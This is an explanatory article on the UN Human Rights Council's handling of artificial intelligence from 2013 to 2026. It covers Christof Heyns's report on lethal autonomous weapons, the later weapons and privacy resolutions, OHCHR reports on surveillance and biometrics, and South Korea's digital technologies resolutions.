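# The UN Human Rights Council and artificial intelligence, 2013 to 2026

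## How the Council works, and its debates on AI weapons since 2013

The United Nations Human Rights Council is a body of 47 states that meets in Geneva to debate human rights and adopt resolutions on them. The UN General Assembly, where every member state has a seat, created the Council in 2006 and elects its members for three-year terms, with a fixed share of seats for each region. Other states can attend, speak and propose resolutions, but cannot vote. The Council's work on artificial intelligence (AI) began in 2013 with weapons that select their own targets. It has since taken up surveillance and digital technology in general, and on 6 October 2026 it adopted its first resolution devoted to AI alone.

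Council resolutions do not bind states. An American delegate noted in October 2022 that they neither change international law nor create obligations under it, according to the UN Human Rights Council's *Summary record of the 42nd meeting* (2022). Resolutions can put agreed wording on record and commission work, usually a report. Experts write the report, states debate it at a later session, and the states that draft the next resolution (called the core group in Geneva) use what they can from it.

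UN staff in the Office of the High Commissioner for Human Rights (OHCHR) write some of these reports. Others come from the special procedures, which are independent experts, such as special rapporteurs, whom the Council appoints to follow one subject or one country. An Advisory Committee of 18 independent experts also writes studies at the Council's request.

Many resolutions pass without a vote, which means only that no member asked for one. A state that dislikes such a text can disassociate itself from the consensus on all or part of it. In October 2022 Eritrea disassociated itself from a resolution on conscientious objection to military service, and India from a single paragraph of another resolution because it mentioned the International Criminal Court, which India has not joined. The resolution still passes, but the state's objection is on record, and the state can cite it later if somebody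 claims that every government has accepted the principle.

### The Heyns report

The weapons debate started with the special rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions, a post that deals with unlawful killing. Christof Heyns, a South African law professor, held the post in 2013. His predecessor had raised robotic weapons in 2010 and asked for an expert group to look at them. Heyns (2013) examined the subject in much more depth in *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions*, dated 9 April, and asked governments to stop and think before building such weapons.

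Heyns adopted a definition already used by the US Department of Defense and by Human Rights Watch, a group campaigning for a ban. It describes lethal autonomous robotics as weapons that, once activated, "select and engage targets without further human intervention". A person still sets the goals and switches the machine on, but the machine chooses the particular target and decides to fire. Armed drones fell outside the definition because a person at a screen made those choices. Heyns was wary of weapons that a person supervises and can override. If such a weapon decided in nanoseconds, using data the supervisor could not access, he thought the person was out of the loop in practice and the weapon belonged inside the definition.

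By 2013, no army had fielded a fully autonomous lethal robot, though some weapons came close. The US Navy's Phalanx system detected incoming missiles and fired at them by itself. Israel's Harpy searched for radar emitters and destroyed them. Samsung's guard robots on the border between the two Koreas had human operators, but also an "automatic mode".

Heyns began from the right to life, which states may not suspend even in war. He worried first that states would go to war more readily if they could send machines, because people's reluctance to die, lose relatives or kill restrains governments. Each war might then kill fewer people, but more frequent wars would raise the total number of deaths. He also expected the weapons to spread beyond the battlefield, as drones had. A government could use them against demonstrators or domestic enemies, and he noted that robots do not question their commanders.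 Human rights law sets stricter conditions for lethal force in policing than the laws of war set for soldiers, so a machine that struggled to comply with the laws of war would do worse in policing.

Heyns thought machines would have difficulty following two rules of international humanitarian law (the laws of war). Distinction requires an attacker to tell fighters from civilians. A robot would have to recognise that a soldier is wounded or surrendering, or tell a civilian holding a large piece of metal from a combatant in plain clothes. Proportionality requires the attacker to weigh the expected harm to civilians against the expected military advantage. This is a value judgement, and the value of a target keeps changing as the fighting goes on. Lawyers explain the rule with phrases such as "common sense" and the "reasonable military commander", and he left open whether anyone could ever turn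 those into code.

Responsibility for a wrongful death is also hard to assign, since a robot cannot be punished. A commander is criminally liable for a subordinate's crime only if they knew or should have known of it and failed to act, and they may not understand the program well enough for that test to be meaningful. No single employee of a manufacturer is likely to understand how all the components interact, and victims would have to sue from another country, often without money. Heyns argued that if nobody can suitably be held responsible, the weapon is unlawful for that reason alone. He suggested that states could name a responsible person in advance, divide liability among several people, or fit recorders and review the footage after every lethal use.

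His remaining argument is moral and does not depend on engineering or legal drafting. He asked whether it would still be wrong to let a machine decide to kill anyone, including an enemy soldier, even if robots obeyed the laws of war and saved lives on average. If it is wrong, Heyns wrote, no other consideration can justify these weapons. He plainly leaned towards that view, writing that machines "lack morality and mortality" and that a human being should make the decision and take responsibility for it. For legal support he cited the Martens Clause, a rule dating from 1899 under which the principles of humanity and the public conscience apply in war alongside the treaties.

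Heyns conceded several points to defenders of autonomous weapons. He accepted that robots do not act out of revenge, panic or fear, and that they do not rape. A frightened soldier who cannot tell whether a stranger is armed may shoot first, whereas a robot can move closer and wait until someone fires at it. A robot can also keep a digital record, which makes its conduct easier to investigate than a soldier's. The roboticist Ronald Arkin had proposed an "ethical governor", software meant to hold a military robot to the laws of war. Heyns acknowledged that if such a machine did better than soldiers, the law might oblige armies to use it. He also accepted that robots could foreseeably comply with the laws of war in some circumstances, especially alongside human troops.

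Heyns's arguments from distinction and proportionality were strong against the machines of 2013 but weaken as sensors and software improve, and new legislation might close the accountability gap. Better machines make the worry about easier wars more serious, but critics had already objected that it would apply equally to drones and precision bombs. Heyns answered that removing the risk to one's own soldiers altogether is different in kind from lowering it, and he doubted that "war" was still the word once that risk was gone. That leaves dignity as the clearest ground for a permanent ban, though it rests on a moral conviction that not everybody holds. Overall, his arguments could justify roughly the pause he asked for, with the burden of proof on those who wanted to deploy the weapons.

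Heyns wanted the Council to call on every state to declare its own moratorium, to last until states had agreed on an international framework. Each moratorium would cover "at least" testing, making, assembling, transferring, acquiring, deploying and using these weapons. The list leaves out research and development. The omission looks deliberate, because elsewhere in the report he named both among the activities that arms treaties restrict, and remarked that the value of free scientific study discourages governments from regulating them. *States discuss UN expert report on 'lethal autonomous robotics'*, from the British campaign group Article 36, nonetheless describes a moratorium on "development". Under Heyns's wording, a laboratory could have gone on designing such a weapon as long as nobody tested or built it, although "at least" invited states to do more.

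He also asked the High Commissioner to convene a panel of specialists, including roboticists and philosophers, to report within a year. As a precedent, he cited a Pentagon directive of November 2012 that barred the development and fielding of such weapons unless officials followed set approval procedures. He called the directive a form of moratorium.

### The 2013 debate and the move to the weapons treaty

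Heyns presented the report on 30 May 2013 and warned of "mechanical slaughter". It was the first time governments had discussed fully autonomous weapons in an international forum. Article 36 counted 24 states in the debate, while the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Consensus* names 20, plus the European Union and Pakistan speaking for the Islamic states. The two accounts agree on the main positions, but both come from groups that wanted a ban. The campaign was a coalition launched the month before the debate, and Article 36 sat on its steering committee.

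Pakistan asked for a treaty that would ban the weapons in advance, modelled on the ban on blinding lasers. Cuba and Sierra Leone supported the moratorium. Brazil said that robots should not make lethal decisions, and Switzerland said that states should never delegate the use of lethal force. Argentina, on behalf of the Latin American and Caribbean states, feared an arms race and a world in which conflict became normal. Only the United Kingdom rejected both a moratorium and a ban, arguing that existing law was enough. The European Union took the same view of the law but wanted further talks. The United States and Germany also wanted further talks, and according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, no state opposed more discussion.

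The lasting disagreement was over where to hold the debate. The European Union wanted a forum that specialised in arms control, and Brazil and France named the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. This 1980 treaty uses separate protocols to ban or restrict particular weapons that cause soldiers needless suffering or strike civilians indiscriminately. In November 2013 its parties agreed to take up autonomous weapons, and they held their first meeting on them in May 2014. A Group of Governmental Experts later took over the work. It decides by consensus, so a single government can hold up a decision.

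Heyns welcomed the move as "an important and serious step forward", but he wanted the Council to stay involved. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Report of the UN Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions* (2014) reproduces his argument that states were less likely to find a lasting solution if only one of the two communities dealt with the problem, since each lacked the other's perspective. He again cited governments' use of drones far from any recognised battlefield as a reason to expect them to use autonomous weapons in the same way.

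### Resolution 51/22 and the quarrel over the forum

No group of states brought the Council a resolution on the subject until 2022, when Austria, Costa Rica, Ecuador, Panama, Peru and Uruguay proposed one. None of the six was a member of the Council at the time. Their draft, *Human rights implications of new and emerging technologies in the military domain* (UN Human Rights Council, 2022), asked only that the Advisory Committee study the matter and report three years later. It did not call for a moratorium.

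The preamble went further, acknowledging that automated decision-making in the military could in certain circumstances contribute to human rights violations, and that unrepresentative data could reproduce existing discrimination. It also stressed that "the human element remains central in the use of force". Mexico's delegate would have preferred to keep an earlier phrase, "meaningful human control", which campaigners had used since 2013 for the idea that a person must play a real part in each attack. Pakistan's delegate deeply regretted that some governments had opposed the phrase.

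The Council adopted the text without a vote on 7 October 2022, as the Geneva Centre's *Action on Draft Resolutions* (2022) confirms, and it became resolution 51/22. Russia had tabled three amendments and withdrew them after the sponsors reworked three paragraphs of the preamble, but it still disassociated itself from the resolution. France announced that it would abstain, although no vote was held.

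Most of the objections in the UN Human Rights Council's record of that morning were about whether the Council was the right forum. Russia's delegate said that the Council lacked the mandate and competence for disarmament, and that the subject belonged with the Conference on Disarmament and the weapons treaty. India's delegate called the draft overly broad and said the Council should not duplicate the work of the Group of Governmental Experts. Poland feared that the group's legitimacy would suffer. The British delegate firmly opposed systems that operate "without meaningful and context-appropriate human involvement", a change of tone since 2013, but she too thought the draft went beyond the Council's mandate. Poland and the United Kingdom still joined the consensus.

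The United States did as well, and made the most substantial criticism of the day. Its delegate agreed that people should remain central to the use of force, but treated this as a matter of how to fight, not as a legal requirement. He knew of no evidence for the preamble's claims about violations and biased data. Precision-guided weapons, he said, had let American forces hit military targets at less risk to civilians. Heyns had conceded something similar in 2013. The American delegate also insisted that the laws of war are the *lex specialis* of armed conflict, the specialised law that takes precedence over general rules.

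That last point matters most, because if human rights law does not apply in wartime, the Council has no business dealing with weapons. The sponsors and their allies maintained that it does apply. Their draft described the two bodies of law as "complementary and mutually reinforcing", and Austria's delegate argued that the other forums were important but had a different focus. Paraguay's delegate added that the Council has a mandate to protect all human rights, including the right to life. The International Court of Justice had taken a middle position in 1996, when it held that the right to life continues in war but that the laws of war determine which killings count as arbitrary. On that reading, human rights law adds fairly little to the judgement of a single battlefield strike.

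It adds much more everywhere else. Soldiers and police buy the same equipment, and companies sell to both. Privacy International, which campaigns on surveillance, drew on its work on facial recognition in its submission to the study, *PI submission on human rights implications of new and emerging technologies*, to argue that the line between military and civilian technology is blurring. A forum built around a treaty on the conduct of war is badly placed to deal with that. The charge of duplication is also weaker if the treaty talks have neglected human rights, and Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots UN Vote Should Spur Treaty Negotiations* (2024) lists human rights law among the concerns the talks had overlooked. Human Rights Watch is hardly neutral, since it has wanted to move the talks to the General Assembly. Still, the objectors in 2022 did not show that the expert group was doing the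 work the sponsors wanted.

### The Advisory Committee's study

According to the UN Human Rights Council Advisory Committee's *Report of the Advisory Committee on its thirty-third session* (2025), 14 of the Committee's 18 members formed the drafting group, with Javier Palummo of Uruguay as rapporteur. The Committee discussed a draft with states in February 2025 and decided, without a vote, to send the final version to the Council. The brief had by then changed slightly from the sponsors' draft resolution, under which the experts were to take account of discussions "about the applicable legal framework". The adopted resolution referred instead to discussions "within the United Nations system", which was closer to what the sceptics had asked for.

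The UN Human Rights Council Advisory Committee's finished study, titled *آثار التكنولوجيات الجديدة والناشئة في المجال العسكري على حقوق الإنسان* (2025) in its Arabic edition, appeared in July 2025 and went before the Council that September. The experts examined military technology through its whole life cycle, from design to use, and did not limit themselves to weapons. They covered neuroscience, biotechnology and nanotechnology as well as AI, and security forces as well as armies. India's complaint about breadth has some force. The experts answered that most of this technology also has civilian uses, so any sharp boundary would be artificial.

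They distinguished systems that support human decisions, for example by sifting intelligence or planning supplies, from systems that can act with little or no human involvement. Public debate tends to conflate AI with autonomy, but a system can have either without the other. They were concerned about decision-support systems too. Software that sorts people into targets, they wrote, reduces a human life to data and makes arbitrary or disproportionate force more likely. They gave the example of an AI system that mistakes a disabled person's assistive device for a weapon. Many systems are also "black boxes" whose reasoning nobody can reconstruct, which leaves a victim without the explanation needed to seek redress. They added that countries of the global South often cannot develop or control these technologies, although their populations may suffer disproportionately from their use.

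The Committee reported that governments were still far from agreement on autonomous weapons. They had no common legal definition because systems vary so much in the human involvement they allow. Supporters of a ban rely on the Martens Clause, while other lawyers read it as a basis for regulation only, and others doubt that it has any legal force. The experts found that everybody accepts that people must keep control of these weapons, but that no specific international rules exist to ensure this.

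The Committee held that human rights law applies in both peace and armed conflict. It wanted governments to work out in detail how each legal rule applies to a new technology, review their own laws in good time, and deal with human rights problems before the technology goes into service. Victims must have an effective remedy. It described the state's duty as one of due diligence, an obligation to make every reasonable effort, which a government can meet even if harm still occurs. Companies should look for human rights risks in advance and prevent them, under the UN's Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights.

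India was as unhappy with the resulting study as it had been with the request for it. In the Permanent Mission of India, Geneva's *Statement by India under Agenda Item 5* (2025), delivered on 25 September 2025, its delegate thanked the Committee, took note of the study and recalled that India had voiced its concerns at the Committee's earlier sessions. By then, though, the sponsors' legal position had gained support. The UN General Assembly's *Artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2024), a resolution adopted that December, affirms that human rights law applies throughout the life cycle of military AI, alongside the laws of war. This contradicts the argument that human rights law has nothing to do with the subject, but a government can accept it and still object, as India does, that the Council is the wrong place to discuss weapons.

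### The rules still to come

Meanwhile, pressure for rules had grown outside the Council. On 22 December 2023 the General Assembly adopted a resolution on the dangers of autonomous weapons by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots UN Vote Should Spur Action Treaty* (2024) took this majority as a sign that governments were ready to negotiate a treaty.

Governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva took a smaller step on 21 November 2026, agreeing after 13 years of discussion to start developing international rules for autonomous weapons ("U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty", The Science Diplomat, November 2026). Experts have two years to draft a text, and governments have not decided whether it will be binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding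 rules. Heyns had wanted states to hold off testing and building these weapons until they agreed on a framework, which they still had not done in late 2026.

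## The resolutions on privacy and surveillance

Less than a week after Heyns presented his report on weapons, newspapers began to publish documents copied by Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency. The documents showed that the agency and its partners collected telephone and internet data on an enormous scale. Brazil and Germany, whose leaders were reportedly among the targets, took the matter to the General Assembly, which adopted a resolution on digital privacy by consensus on 18 December 2013. According to GICJ, a Geneva campaign group, states affirmed that people have the same rights online as offline and asked the High Commissioner for a report on surveillance at home and abroad.

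On 26 March 2015 the Council adopted resolution 28/16, *The Right to Privacy in the Digital Age*, which created a special rapporteur on privacy. The Council has since extended the post. Later resolutions in the series have the same title and are easiest to tell apart by number.

### From intercepted calls to AI

Resolution 34/7, *The Right to Privacy in the Digital Age*, which the Council adopted on 23 March 2017, extended the series beyond eavesdropping. States noted that metadata (records of who contacted whom, when and from where) can reveal as much about a person as the messages themselves. They also worried that automatic processing of personal data "for individual profiling" could lead to discrimination. In the 2018 report that the resolution requested, OHCHR warned that big data and AI could let governments and companies predict and even manipulate people's behaviour.

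Resolution 42/15, *The right to privacy in the digital age* (2019), appears to be the first Council resolution in the series to mention AI. The Council adopted it on 26 September 2019. Austria, Brazil, Germany, Liechtenstein and Mexico led the resolution, and Sexual Rights Initiative counted 55 co-sponsors in *Sexual Rights at HRC 42* (2019). Some of the wording came from the General Assembly, which had invited discussion of AI and privacy in December 2018.

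In resolution 42/15, states accepted that AI could pose "serious risks to the right to privacy", especially when used for identification, tracking, profiling, facial recognition, behavioural prediction and the scoring of individuals. Negotiators have reused that list since. The resolution also asked the High Commissioner to hold a one-day seminar on AI and privacy and to write a report for the Council's September 2020 session. The seminar took place online in May 2020. The report came a year late, on 13 September 2021.

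### OHCHR's report of September 2021

OHCHR's *The right to privacy in the digital age* (2021) starts by arguing that AI systems typically need a great deal of data, often about identifiable people, which gives companies and governments a reason to collect as much as they can. Data brokers merge and sell the records, largely out of public view. A person who is anonymous in one data set may become identifiable when someone combines it with another. Data kept for years can also serve purposes that nobody had in mind when collecting it.

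Software can use such data to infer things that people never disclosed, including their health, their political leanings and what they may do next. OHCHR thought that these inferences affected privacy and personal autonomy even when they were correct. The outputs are probabilities, so some will be wrong, and even a small error rate does great harm at scale. A system that wrongly flagged one face in a thousand would flag a thousand innocent people in a city of a million. OHCHR concluded that a prediction alone should not count as reasonable suspicion.

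Software trained on police records can perpetuate discrimination. If police have concentrated on one minority for years, their records will show more offences among that group, and the software will tend to send officers back to it. Citing a 2020 report by the Council's special rapporteur on racism, OHCHR added that facial recognition can be used to profile people by ethnicity, race or national origin. It also described a Dutch system for detecting welfare fraud, which let authorities combine previously separate records on work, housing, benefits and health insurance. The authorities had aimed it at poor and minority neighbourhoods, and a Dutch court banned it for infringing the right to privacy.

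Biometric recognition compares a digital representation of someone's face, fingerprint, iris, voice or gait with others in a database and estimates the probability of a match. Police can increasingly do this at a distance and in real time. OHCHR shared the common concern about false matches, but its main objection was that authorities could systematically identify and follow people in public places, which would discourage them from speaking, meeting and protesting. It was more dismissive of software meant to read emotions from faces, which it said "lacks a solid scientific basis".

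International law allows a government to interfere with privacy if a sufficiently precise law permits it, the purpose is legitimate, and the measure is necessary and proportionate. The measure must also be the least intrusive one available. OHCHR used this test to separate two kinds of restriction on AI:

- A ban is for uses that can never pass the test or that are discriminatory by nature. OHCHR's examples were governments' social scoring of individuals and systems that sort people into groups on prohibited grounds such as race.
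- A moratorium is for uses that carry a high risk but might become acceptable. OHCHR wanted states to halt the sale and use of such systems until adequate safeguards existed, and singled out remote biometric recognition in public spaces.

The report is less clear about when the biometric moratorium should end. In one passage, OHCHR wanted it to last until states had ensured that the technology "cannot violate human rights", a standard that no police equipment could meet. Under its formal recommendations, the moratorium could end once the authorities had carried out earlier UN recommendations and shown that they complied with privacy and data protection standards and that the system had no significant accuracy problems or discriminatory effects. Vendors can work on accuracy, but a more accurate system is also better at following everybody in a crowd. OHCHR's main objection therefore points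 towards a ban on at least some uses of live facial recognition, but it did not recommend one.

### What states accepted

The Council responded to the report with resolution 48/4, *Right to privacy in the digital age* (2021), which it adopted without a vote on 7 October 2021, just over three weeks after the report's date. On 12 October 2023, it adopted resolution 54/21, also called *Right to privacy in the digital age* (2023), again without a vote. The table compares the main recommendations with both resolutions.

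| OHCHR's advice, 2021 | Resolution 48/4, 2021 | Resolution 54/21, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Ban AI applications that cannot comply with human rights law | No ban | No ban, but some applications "may not be compatible" with that law |
| Halt the sale and use of high-risk AI until safeguards exist | No halt; states should reduce risks through regulation or "other appropriate mechanisms" | No halt; much the same wording |
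| Halt remote biometric recognition in public spaces | No halt; states should ensure that biometric tools do not enable "arbitrary or unlawful surveillance" | No halt; the same request, plus "serious concerns" about proportionality |
| Conduct human rights due diligence throughout the AI life cycle, with regular impact assessments | Encourages due diligence, without the assessments | Encourages both |
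| Require adequate explanations of AI-supported decisions that significantly affect rights | Nothing | Encourages companies to promote "adequate explainability" |
| Do more against discrimination caused by AI | Accepts this for states and companies | Accepts this for states and companies |

States adopted OHCHR's procedural advice but not the prohibitions it recommended. They copied its text on due diligence, the process of finding and preventing harm to human rights, almost word for word, including the list of stages at which a system needs checking. Agreeing to that text did not require any state to give up a technology. The short time between report and resolution might explain some of the omissions in 2021, but not why the ban and the moratorium were still missing in 2023.

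In 2019 the Council called on states to establish or maintain independent oversight of their own surveillance, by judges, officials or parliaments. The 2021 resolution also omits that paragraph. It mentions "human oversight" of technology, but a police officer who checks a computer's match could provide this without being independent of the police. In 2023 states agreed to consider data protection laws that "could include" independent authorities, which is much weaker than the 2019 request.

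The Association for Progressive Communications (APC) welcomed resolution 48/4 but wanted the Council to support a global moratorium on private surveillance technology and a ban on tools that cannot comply with human rights law. OHCHR's 2022 report, which the resolution had requested, described how investigators had exposed spying on judges, lawyers, doctors, union leaders and academics. It also discussed NSO Group, the Israeli company that makes the Pegasus spyware.

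The resolutions advanced most clearly on encryption. In 2019 states said that encryption "can be important" for human rights, and in 2021 they said that it is important. In 2023 they called on one another to promote "strong encryption" and recognised that restricting access to it may be an unlawful or arbitrary surveillance technique. But all three resolutions allow restrictions that comply with human rights law, so a government that wants access to private messages can claim that its restriction complies.

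The 2023 text is vaguer on AI itself. It says that some applications "may not be compatible" with the law but names none, so it commits nobody to anything. States had gone further that July in resolution 53/29, on digital technologies in general, which said that certain AI applications "present an unacceptable risk to human rights". ECNL's *UN HRC resolutions offer crucial safeguards for civil society* (2023) pointed out, however, that this resolution did not call for a ban or moratorium either.

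In *UN* (2023), ARTICLE 19, a group that campaigns for free expression, treated the October wording as the start of a set of "red lines" and asked for bans next time. It gave emotion recognition as its example of a technology that could never be necessary or proportionate. The 2021 resolution had listed emotional recognition among the technologies of concern, but the 2023 resolution does not. ARTICLE 19 also criticised the core group of Austria, Brazil, Germany and Mexico for leaving out social media monitoring, which many delegations had raised repeatedly.

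In resolution 54/21, the Council asked OHCHR for another report, on discrimination in the collection and processing of data, by September 2024. It debated the report a year after that deadline. According to Humanists International's *The right to privacy in the digital age* (2025), the report showed that data-driven technologies often reinforce existing discrimination, which OHCHR had already said in 2021.

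### The 2025 resolution on human rights defenders

The call to stop using some AI eventually entered a Council resolution on protecting human rights defenders from new technologies. Defenders are people who act, alone or with others, to promote or protect human rights, and governments that want to silence them have a strong reason to buy surveillance tools. The Council adopted the resolution, 58/23, on 4 April 2025, with Norway leading it. More than 50 states co-sponsored it, according to *A digital milestone* (Baltazar and Martins, 2025).

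Negotiators took 12 informal sessions to reach agreement, as recorded in *HRC58* (2025) by the International Service for Human Rights (ISHR), a Geneva group that works with human rights defenders. They removed an explicit reference to "transnational repression", the pursuit of critics abroad, but kept a paragraph expressing grave concern about the practice. Some delegations even disputed the established term "human rights defenders", according to *Beobachtungen zur 58. Tagung des UN-Menschenrechtsrates* (2025) by Forum Menschenrechte, a German network of human rights groups.

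Russia, which was no longer a member of the Council, proposed four amendments and withdrew one. China supported the other three. Forum Menschenrechte reports that these amendments would, among other things, have justified criminalising human rights defenders in some circumstances. The Council rejected all three by large majorities and adopted the resolution without a vote. China and several other states then disassociated themselves from the consensus.

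The paragraph on AI calls on states "to refrain from or cease the use or transfer" of new technologies, including AI applications and spyware, that are "impossible to operate" in compliance with human rights law or that pose "undue risks" to human rights. The restriction applies "unless and until" adequate safeguards are in place.

These conditions remove much of the text's force. Hardly any government will concede that its spyware is impossible to use lawfully, since it can always give the example of a warrant against a kidnapper. "Undue" implies that some risk is acceptable, and each government decides how much. A state that already has a surveillance law can call that law a safeguard. The "unless and until" clause also makes little sense for technology that is impossible to operate lawfully, because no safeguard could make its use lawful.

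That oddity probably comes from OHCHR's 2021 recommendation, which used very similar language but treated two cases separately. OHCHR wanted a ban on systems that can never be used lawfully, and a moratorium on high-risk systems "unless and until" safeguards exist. The 2025 text merges the two cases and drops the word "ban". It also covers less, since a ban would bind companies too, while "refrain from or cease" concerns only what states themselves use and transfer. It still goes well beyond the privacy resolutions. Under 58/23 a government should have safeguards in place before it uses a risky system, whereas in 2021 and 2023 states had agreed only to manage the risks. Lawyers for human rights defenders can use that difference, although the resolution does not bind any court.

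The paragraph on spyware has a similar weakness. States should "refrain from and cease" measures that violate human rights, including the targeted use of spyware against defenders, because such actions "may be incompatible" with human rights law. The phrase "may be incompatible" leaves open whether the practice is a violation, although the paragraph has already listed it as one. A government accused of hacking an activist's phone could quote that phrase in its defence.

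The wording on biometrics is the strongest of the three. It calls on states to ensure that neither public nor private actors use biometric recognition, including facial recognition, for mass surveillance, with no exception for systems that have safeguards. Baltazar and Martins, writing for APC, call this a first for any UN resolution. The resolution does not define "mass surveillance", so it is hard to settle whether the term covers police who scan every face in a station to find 50 wanted people. The police could say they are searching for only 50 people, but campaigners would call it mass surveillance because everyone is scanned. The resolution still allows other biometric uses if they are lawful, necessary and proportionate, the test OHCHR applied in 2021.

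### The General Assembly's text of November 2026

Norway brought the subject to the UN General Assembly in 2026. ISHR's *UNGA81* (2026) says that the 2025 resolution and the OHCHR report it requested informed the theme of the new draft resolution. The Assembly's Third Committee, which handles human rights, adopted the draft on 17 November by 167 votes to 4, with 8 abstentions. The plenary normally confirms the committee's texts in December.

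ISHR's *Civil society call for support for the resolution on human rights defenders* (2026) says that the new text pays more attention to spyware, biometric surveillance and AI than earlier Assembly resolutions on defenders. The text expresses grave concern about governments that pursue critics abroad, and it says that technology companies, including sellers of surveillance tools, have a responsibility to carry out due diligence. The call urges governments to vote for the resolution and stresses that these provisions "do not establish new human rights standards or obligations". This was a sensible assurance to give hesitant diplomats, but it also means that a state could vote in favour without accepting any new limit on its surveillance.

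Such resolutions had passed by consensus at every session but one since 1998. China and Russia forced a vote at that session, according to ISHR's *General Assembly adopts important resolution on human rights defenders*. In 2026, China, Russia and North Korea abstained. Pozirk's *Belarus among four countries to vote against human rights defenders' safety* (2026) reported that Argentina, Belarus, Israel and the United States voted against.

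## The digital technologies resolutions of 2019 to 2025

By 2019 the Council had separate resolutions on digital privacy, the internet and the sexual exploitation of children online. But one piece of software can affect several rights at once. The Dutch system for detecting welfare fraud, for example, raised questions about privacy, discrimination and access to benefits. South Korea proposed that the Council consider all human rights and all digital technologies together, and has led a resolution on the subject every two years since.

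In *UN Human Rights Council Adopts ROK-led Resolution* (2025), South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs calls the country a "global ICT leader" and describes the series as balanced between the benefits and the harms of technology. That balance is useful in Geneva because many governments worry more about missing out on new technology than about its dangers. The sponsors have written about closing digital divides since the first text.

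| Resolution | How the Council adopted it | Work it ordered |
|---|---|---|
| 41/11, 11 July 2019 | Without a vote | Advisory Committee study; panel discussion |
| 47/23, 13 July 2021 | 44 votes to 0, with 3 abstentions | OHCHR reports on technology companies and on technical standards |
| 53/29, 14 July 2023 | Without a vote; China and India disassociated themselves | OHCHR survey of UN work and its gaps; second OHCHR report on technology companies |
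| 59/11, 7 July 2025 | Without a vote | OHCHR study of what states and companies must do; regular meetings of UN bodies; a meeting open to companies, academics and campaigners |

### The first two texts

Resolution 41/11, *New and emerging digital technologies and human rights* (2019), is short and cautious. States said that the effects of rapid technological change on human rights "are not fully understood" and that change might come "at an exponential pace". They did not mention AI or list any rights at risk. They asked the Advisory Committee to study the subject over two years, without extra money, and suggest how the Council could deal with it.

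The UN Human Rights Council Advisory Committee's *Possible impacts, opportunities and challenges of new and emerging digital technologies* (A/HRC/47/52) is dated 19 May 2021. McGregor, in *Researching the Human Rights Impact of New and Emerging Digital Technologies*, quotes its definition of these technologies as innovations that "transform the boundaries between virtual, physical and biological spaces". This definition would cover both brain implants and chatbots. According to Global Partners Digital's *Guardrails and coordination on AI* (2023), the Committee assessed the effects of these technologies, described good practice in countries and regions, and called for a systematic review of human rights and new technology across the UN.

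The Council adopted resolution 47/23, *New and emerging digital technologies and human rights* (2021), less than two months after the date of the study. States now named specific rights at risk, including privacy, free expression, peaceful assembly and equality. They also mentioned internet shutdowns, censorship and unlawful surveillance among the responses to COVID-19. This resolution is the only one in the series that went to a vote. China, Eritrea and Venezuela abstained, while India and Russia voted in favour.

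States asked OHCHR for two reports, each following a meeting of experts. One was on how technology companies should apply the UN's Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights. The other was on technical standards, which human rights diplomats had seldom discussed.

### Who writes the technical standards

A technical standard is an agreed way of doing something, such as sending a web page or connecting a phone to a network. Engineers usually adopt standards by consensus, and companies usually follow them voluntarily. OHCHR's *Human rights and technical standard-setting processes for new and emerging digital technologies* (2023), document A/HRC/53/42, describes how standards affect even people who have never heard of them. The internet's basic protocols did not include encryption, and this omission helped governments build mass surveillance programmes. The system that translates website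 names into addresses gives censors a convenient place to block a site. But in 2015 engineers introduced error code 451, which marks a page as unavailable for legal reasons and so makes censorship easier to notice and challenge.

Standards for AI can matter in the same way. One from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers sets out methods for finding and removing bias in algorithms. Some governments accept compliance with a standard as evidence that a company has obeyed the law, so the engineers who write the standard may in effect decide how much bias is legal.

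OHCHR found that these committees were far from representative. Data presented in 2021 showed that Americans made up 38.9 per cent of participants at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which maintains the internet's main standards. One estimate put the share of women there at 15 per cent. The World Wide Web Consortium, which maintains the standards for web pages, had nobody from Africa, Central America or South America in any of the bodies for which it published figures. A large company can pay staff to attend weeks of meetings every year, while a small campaign group may struggle to follow the development of a single standard. At the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, governments can also object to the membership of particular groups.

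OHCHR wanted standards bodies to assess the human rights effects of each standard, check what happens after adoption and create a way to appeal. It also wanted them to publish their drafts and minutes, and to cut or waive their fees. The attendance figures show who is missing, but they do not prove that the standards would have been different had those people attended. OHCHR claimed only that wider participation "may" lead to better standards. The Council has little power over private engineering bodies. Its members have more influence at the International Telecommunication Union, where only states can vote, but those states would have to give up their right to object.

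### Resolution 53/29 and the turn to AI

OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, and the sponsors of the next resolution decided to focus it on AI. By then the core group was Austria, Brazil, Denmark, Morocco, Singapore and South Korea. AFP's *UN rights council calls for AI transparency* (2023) described the resolution as the Council's first look at the development of AI. The resolution was the first in this series to mention AI, but the privacy resolutions had mentioned it since 2019.

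Resolution 53/29, *New and emerging digital technologies and human rights* (2023), repeats the list of risky uses from the privacy resolutions and adds "the generation of synthetic photorealistic images". That phrase is the text's only explicit reference to generative AI, which produces text, pictures or sound. The resolution also extends the list of rights that AI could harm beyond privacy to include freedom of thought, a fair hearing, and economic and social rights. In 2021, states had referred to risks that new technologies "may have" for human rights, but the 2023 resolution omits the word "may".

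The main paragraph on AI is about protecting human rights throughout a system's life cycle. Discrimination, for example, can result from a system's "conception, design, use, deployment and further deployment". "Further deployment" matters because organisations often reuse software. A hospital might buy a program to decide which patients need a nurse's visit, and an insurer might later use it to set prices, which a check at the design stage would miss.

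States also wanted "adequate explainability" for decisions that AI supports, which is different from transparency. An agency is transparent if it discloses that it uses software to assess claims, but a claimant whose benefits have stopped needs to know why the software flagged that particular claim. The required explanation depends on the level of risk to human rights, so a prison sentence needs a fuller explanation than a film recommendation. The resolution does not define "adequate". States used the phrase "adequate explainability" again in the privacy resolution that October.

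The data used to train algorithms should be "accurate, relevant and representative and audited against encoded bias". The audit matters most, because even accurate and complete records can reflect past discrimination, as police data sometimes do. Making data representative can also mean collecting more information about minorities, who may have good reason not to want a government to hold it. States addressed this only in general terms, saying that the collection, sharing and deletion of data should be consistent with each state's obligations under human rights law.

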